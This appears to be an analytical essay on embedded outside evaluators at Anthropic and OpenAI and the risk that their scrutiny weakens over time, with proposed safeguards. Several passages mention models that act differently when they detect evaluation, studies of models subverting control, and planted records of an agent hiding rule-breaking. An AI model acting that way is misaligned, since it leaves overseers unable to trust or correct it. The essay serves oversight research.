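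In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded assessors, outside evaluators working inside the company, would have ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic began in October with six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

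OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

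AI companies don't pay METR or Transluce the way polluting plants in Gujarat paid their auditors. METR is funded mostly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though it discloses that it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

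The companies do control access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who get access, decides whether to grant their requests to see more, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's and Apollo's pilots both have end dates, so any further work needs OpenAI's consent.

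Anthropic has compared METR's position with that of resident bank examiners. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic may be willing to change this, as it plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

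### When the same assessors stay

If the same few people keep assessing the same company, they will probably report fewer problems than equally skilled newcomers would. The evidence for this is moderate. Florida's restaurant inspectors reported fewer problems on their second visit, and medical device plants had more recalls after repeat visits by the same investigator. But a frontier model is far harder to understand than a kitchen, and an assessor may need months to learn where the useful records are. Familiarity should help at first and may do harm later, but nobody has measured when the harm starts to outweigh the benefit.

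METR, as an organisation, already returns to inspect the same developer. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 reports on models that it evaluated in partnership with their developers between March 2023 and September 2026, nine of which covered OpenAI models. METR may have used different staff each time, which would reduce habituation but have less effect on the relationship between METR and OpenAI.

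METR says that relationship has already affected its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. It let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its confidential information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced this choice and some smaller ones, including setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

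METR stands by its conclusions, and few organisations would have admitted to these concessions. They came in a pilot, so a long run of uneventful reviews is unlikely to explain them. An assessor who depends on a company's goodwill has much the same reason to be tactful in the first week as in the fifth year. Rotating METR's staff would not remove that reason, nor would replacing METR with another organisation that also needed an invitation.

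Friendships could add to the effect. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. This is close to the situation where Kwak expects regulators to adopt the industry's views. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a fair description of what other professions require, though the same standard may be too strict for a field with so few experts.

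### When releases come quickly

Frequent releases will push reviewers to compare each new model with the last one instead of starting afresh. The evidence for this is strong because reviewers of aircraft and medical devices do it routinely, and their rules direct them to. AI reviewers have even less time. In 2025 METR published evaluations covering OpenAI models on 31 January, 27 February, 16 April, 7 August and 19 November, an average of 73 days apart. The FAA usually takes at least five years to certify a new airliner.

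The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) already allows such comparisons. It asks companies to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, but exempts a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has been fully assessed. This resembles the "substantial equivalence" standard the FDA uses to clear most medical devices. The EU exemption is narrower, though, because the new model must not score higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, which should exclude most flagship releases.

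Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, work in a somewhat similar way. According to METR (2026), the part of the February 2026 report that dealt with automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". It is reasonable to assume that a weaker model is no more dangerous in this respect. A slightly stronger model is a harder case, because a reviewer must decide how much of the old argument still holds.

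Small increases in risk can add up. Suppose reviewers accept any model whose measured risk is at most 10 per cent above its predecessor's. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). At one release every 73 days, that would take two years. There is only moderate evidence that reviewers will overlook this accumulation. It comes mainly from NASA, the Boeing 737 and one artificial hip, which researchers chose to study because something had gone wrong.

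A fixed threshold should help because it stays the same when the models change. But somebody still has to decide whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic alone had made that judgement, the public would not have known about the dispute.

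### When the team is small

Small teams will depend on evidence that the company selects. This is the safest prediction because FAA engineers did so with the 747-400's computers in 1989 and with United's safety data in the 2020s, and AI assessors are doing it now. The evidence METR used to review Anthropic's February report included a draft of the company's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

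OpenAI's terms limit what assessors can learn from staff. Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

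Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The 737 MAX investigation suggests that this gap is serious, because Boeing's plans to play down MCAS and keep its old cockpit alerts appeared in meeting minutes and an internal presentation. An assessor who saw only finished safety documents would have missed them. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

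A small team also has to leave most things unexamined. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the largest training run. If a company doubles its number of important training runs and the assessors can still study only one, the chance that they examine any given run halves, even if they are as careful as before. Choosing the largest run is sensible, but a company that knows the rule can predict which runs won't be examined.

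### When alarm fades

If a government or company tightens control after an incident without saying what would justify loosening it, control will probably loosen as attention moves on. The evidence for this is weak because it comes mostly from the FAA's return of authority to Boeing. Without published criteria for that decision, it is hard to tell whether the FAA acted because Boeing had improved or because alarm had faded.

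AI companies may have provided a small example. Altman promised employee-like access on 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. The terms OpenAI announced 65 days later were much narrower, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

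An innocent explanation is that caution is reasonable in a first pilot with outsiders, and OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. If that happens while memory of the attack is fading, the prediction will have failed in this case.

### Why AI might be different

AI models change more from one version to the next than aircraft do. An assessor who sees new abilities every few months has less chance to habituate than an inspector who has seen 900 similar aircraft. A company's good record should also earn it less trust than in aviation, because that record is based on models unlike the latest one. But new abilities also make a regulator's lack of expertise more harmful, so for frontier models, that lack seems a more likely cause of deference than habituation.

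AI assessors also have no power to delay a release. When the FAA or England's Building Safety Regulator falls behind, companies wait and complain, and politicians press the regulator to hurry. That pressure is weaker on AI assessors because companies don't have to wait for them. But overwork in aviation should at least cause delays before it causes bad approvals, whereas an AI company can release its model before the assessor has finished.

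The most encouraging difference from the Boeing case is that some AI assessors can disagree in public, as METR did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The Boeing designees who knew about the 10-second MCAS test didn't even tell the FAA.

Readers can't always check such a dissent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Earlier that year, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in one of Anthropic's reports and judged that publishing the passages would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Both decisions may have been right, but they leave the public deferring to METR, so METR's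 own scrutiny matters more as redactions grow.

Incentives also differ, since a Boeing designee draws a salary from Boeing, while METR's staff do not work for Anthropic. But AI companies can offer other rewards. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that might hire them, and a takeover offer is worth much more than a job. OpenAI's rules for its assessors, though, include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

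Unlike aircraft wings, some AI models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, which makes them harder to assess. Assessors could therefore miss more defects over time simply because newer models are better at telling tests from real use. This would resemble the concealment in the MAX case, except that the company might not know about the defects either.

### Markets, approval or audits

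In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments set the safety outcomes and leave much of the work to competing private regulators. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government would oversee the market. Clark and Hadfield doubt that governments can keep up alone, noting that Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's total spending was about $6 billion.

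They consider the 737 MAX crashes and the credit rating agencies' part in the 2008 financial crisis warnings about the limits of mixing public and private regulation. They find private certification of medical devices and the regulation of lawyers in Britain more encouraging. They also acknowledge that private regulators might be captured or collude with their customers, and suggest that good market design can reduce this risk.

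English building control, where inspectors competed for customers, is a discouraging precedent for private AI regulators. Clark and Hadfield would address this problem by having the government directly regulate the private regulators and hold them to outcomes it had set. This could work for frequent harms, such as errors in medical advice, because a bad regulator would soon have a visibly bad record.

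Judging private regulators by their safety records would work poorly for catastrophes. Suppose that companies under a lax regulator face a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year, and those under a strict one face 0.5 per cent. After ten years, the lax regulator has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record and the strict one 95 per cent. The government would usually see no difference between them, but the companies would have noticed which one was easier to satisfy.

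Approval regulation would give a public agency the power that AI assessors now lack. A company would have to carry out required tests and obtain a licence before release, much as drug makers do. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) concluded in *An FDA for AI?* that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product that needs approval is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain.

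An agency with the power to approve AI systems could withhold approval until a company answered its questions. It would also have the same problems as other approving agencies. Legislators would probably set deadlines, a backlog would create pressure to delegate, and staff would then have their own past approvals to defend. These problems don't make approval a bad idea, but it would need safeguards against drift from the start, before a run of uneventful approvals made them look unnecessary.

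Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would instead have private auditors verify companies' safety claims using confidential information. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice and has auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, which would have mattered most for MCAS, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

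Several proposals from Brundage and colleagues deal directly with deference. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Audit findings would expire when the system changed enough to undermine them. A new body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much like the board that oversees the firms auditing American public companies. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

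The paper's many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all expect more work under such a system. The reasoning is still sound. Of the three approaches, auditing is closest to the arrangement that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, provided that someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor. Otherwise, it would have much the same weakness as regulatory markets.

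### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Few safeguards against growing deference have been properly tested in any field. The table lists those an AI regulator could most easily adopt.

| Safeguard | Evidence from other fields | Present use in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements | Strong: a field experiment in Gujarat cut false reports of compliance by 80%, though it tested the measures together | Companies choose their assessors |
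| Different assessors on consecutive reviews | Moderate: fewer recalls followed when a colleague had inspected the device plant in between | OpenAI uses several organisations but gives each its own subject |
| Training sessions with many planted defects | Moderate in the laboratory, with more false alarms as a side effect | Not part of the announced programmes |
| A waiting period before taking a job in the industry | Indirect: patent examiners favoured possible employers | OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods |
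| Published criteria for loosening control | None: the FAA has not published any for Boeing | Not part of the announced programmes |
| Findings that expire when the system changes | None | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues |

Assigning assessors at random is the strongest safeguard, but AI companies would find it the hardest to accept because assessors they didn't yet trust would see their commercial secrets. As a compromise, a regulator could let each company reject a few candidates for security reasons and then draw at random from the rest. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so the companies know how to vet candidates.

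### Measuring drift directly

A regulator could check whether its assessors were becoming laxer by planting defects for them to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, failed. This was a single exercise, but a regulator that repeated it every year with new hidden flaws would have a record of how well its assessors were doing.

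Planting flawed transcripts would take much less work than building a flawed model for every test. Assessors read records of what AI agents did during training or internal use, and Transluce alone will have access to a large number of them. A regulator could add invented records in which an agent breaks a rule and hides it, then count how many the assessors report. Aviation has no equally easy test, because nobody can plant dozens of faulty airliners in a factory.

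For the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in scrutiny from 0.8 to 0.4 between two years, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a regulator would have to plant about 23 records in each year. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.8 to 0.6, would take about 82 records a year. Planting that many transcripts is feasible, but planting that many whole models is not.

Planted records should stay rare among the real ones. In the search experiments, people found a larger share of targets when targets were common, so planting many violations would make assessors look more alert than they normally are. If one record in a hundred is planted, a test with 82 planted records needs 8,200 records in total. Assessors who use AI tools to read transcripts could easily review that many, but the test would then measure the tools as well as the people, and a change of tool could be mistaken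 for a change in the assessors' vigilance.

Random second reviews would catch problems that nobody thought to plant. The regulator would pick some completed assessments at random and give the same evidence to another organisation, without the first team's conclusions. The overlap between the two lists of problems would give a rough estimate of how many both teams had missed. The same method could work for FAA and Boeing inspectors examining the same aircraft. OpenAI has four assessors but gave them largely separate tasks. Giving two of them the same task would reduce coverage somewhat but reveal far more about how reliable each one is.

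Neither method would necessarily reveal a standard that had shifted for everybody. To detect such a shift, a regulator could keep old cases and show them to new reviewers without the original verdict. If reviewers in 2029 accepted evidence that their predecessors had found inadequate in 2026, the standard would have moved, perhaps for good reasons. METR has made this kind of comparison easier by publishing both its original review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and an updated one. It recommended that readers use the original.

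Transluce plans to publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI approved or declined. A regulator could collect the same list from every assessor at almost no cost and track the results over several years. A rising approval rate would be a good sign if assessors were still making difficult requests. If the number of requests had also fallen, assessors might have stopped asking for access they didn't expect to get.

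Someone other than the assessor and the company should run these tests. A company that knew which records were fake could guess what its assessors would look at, and an assessor that graded its own work would have a reason to be generous. Brundage and colleagues want a body to audit the auditors, and that body would be a natural choice. It would need the company's help to make the planted records realistic, so a few employees would have to know about them and keep them secret.
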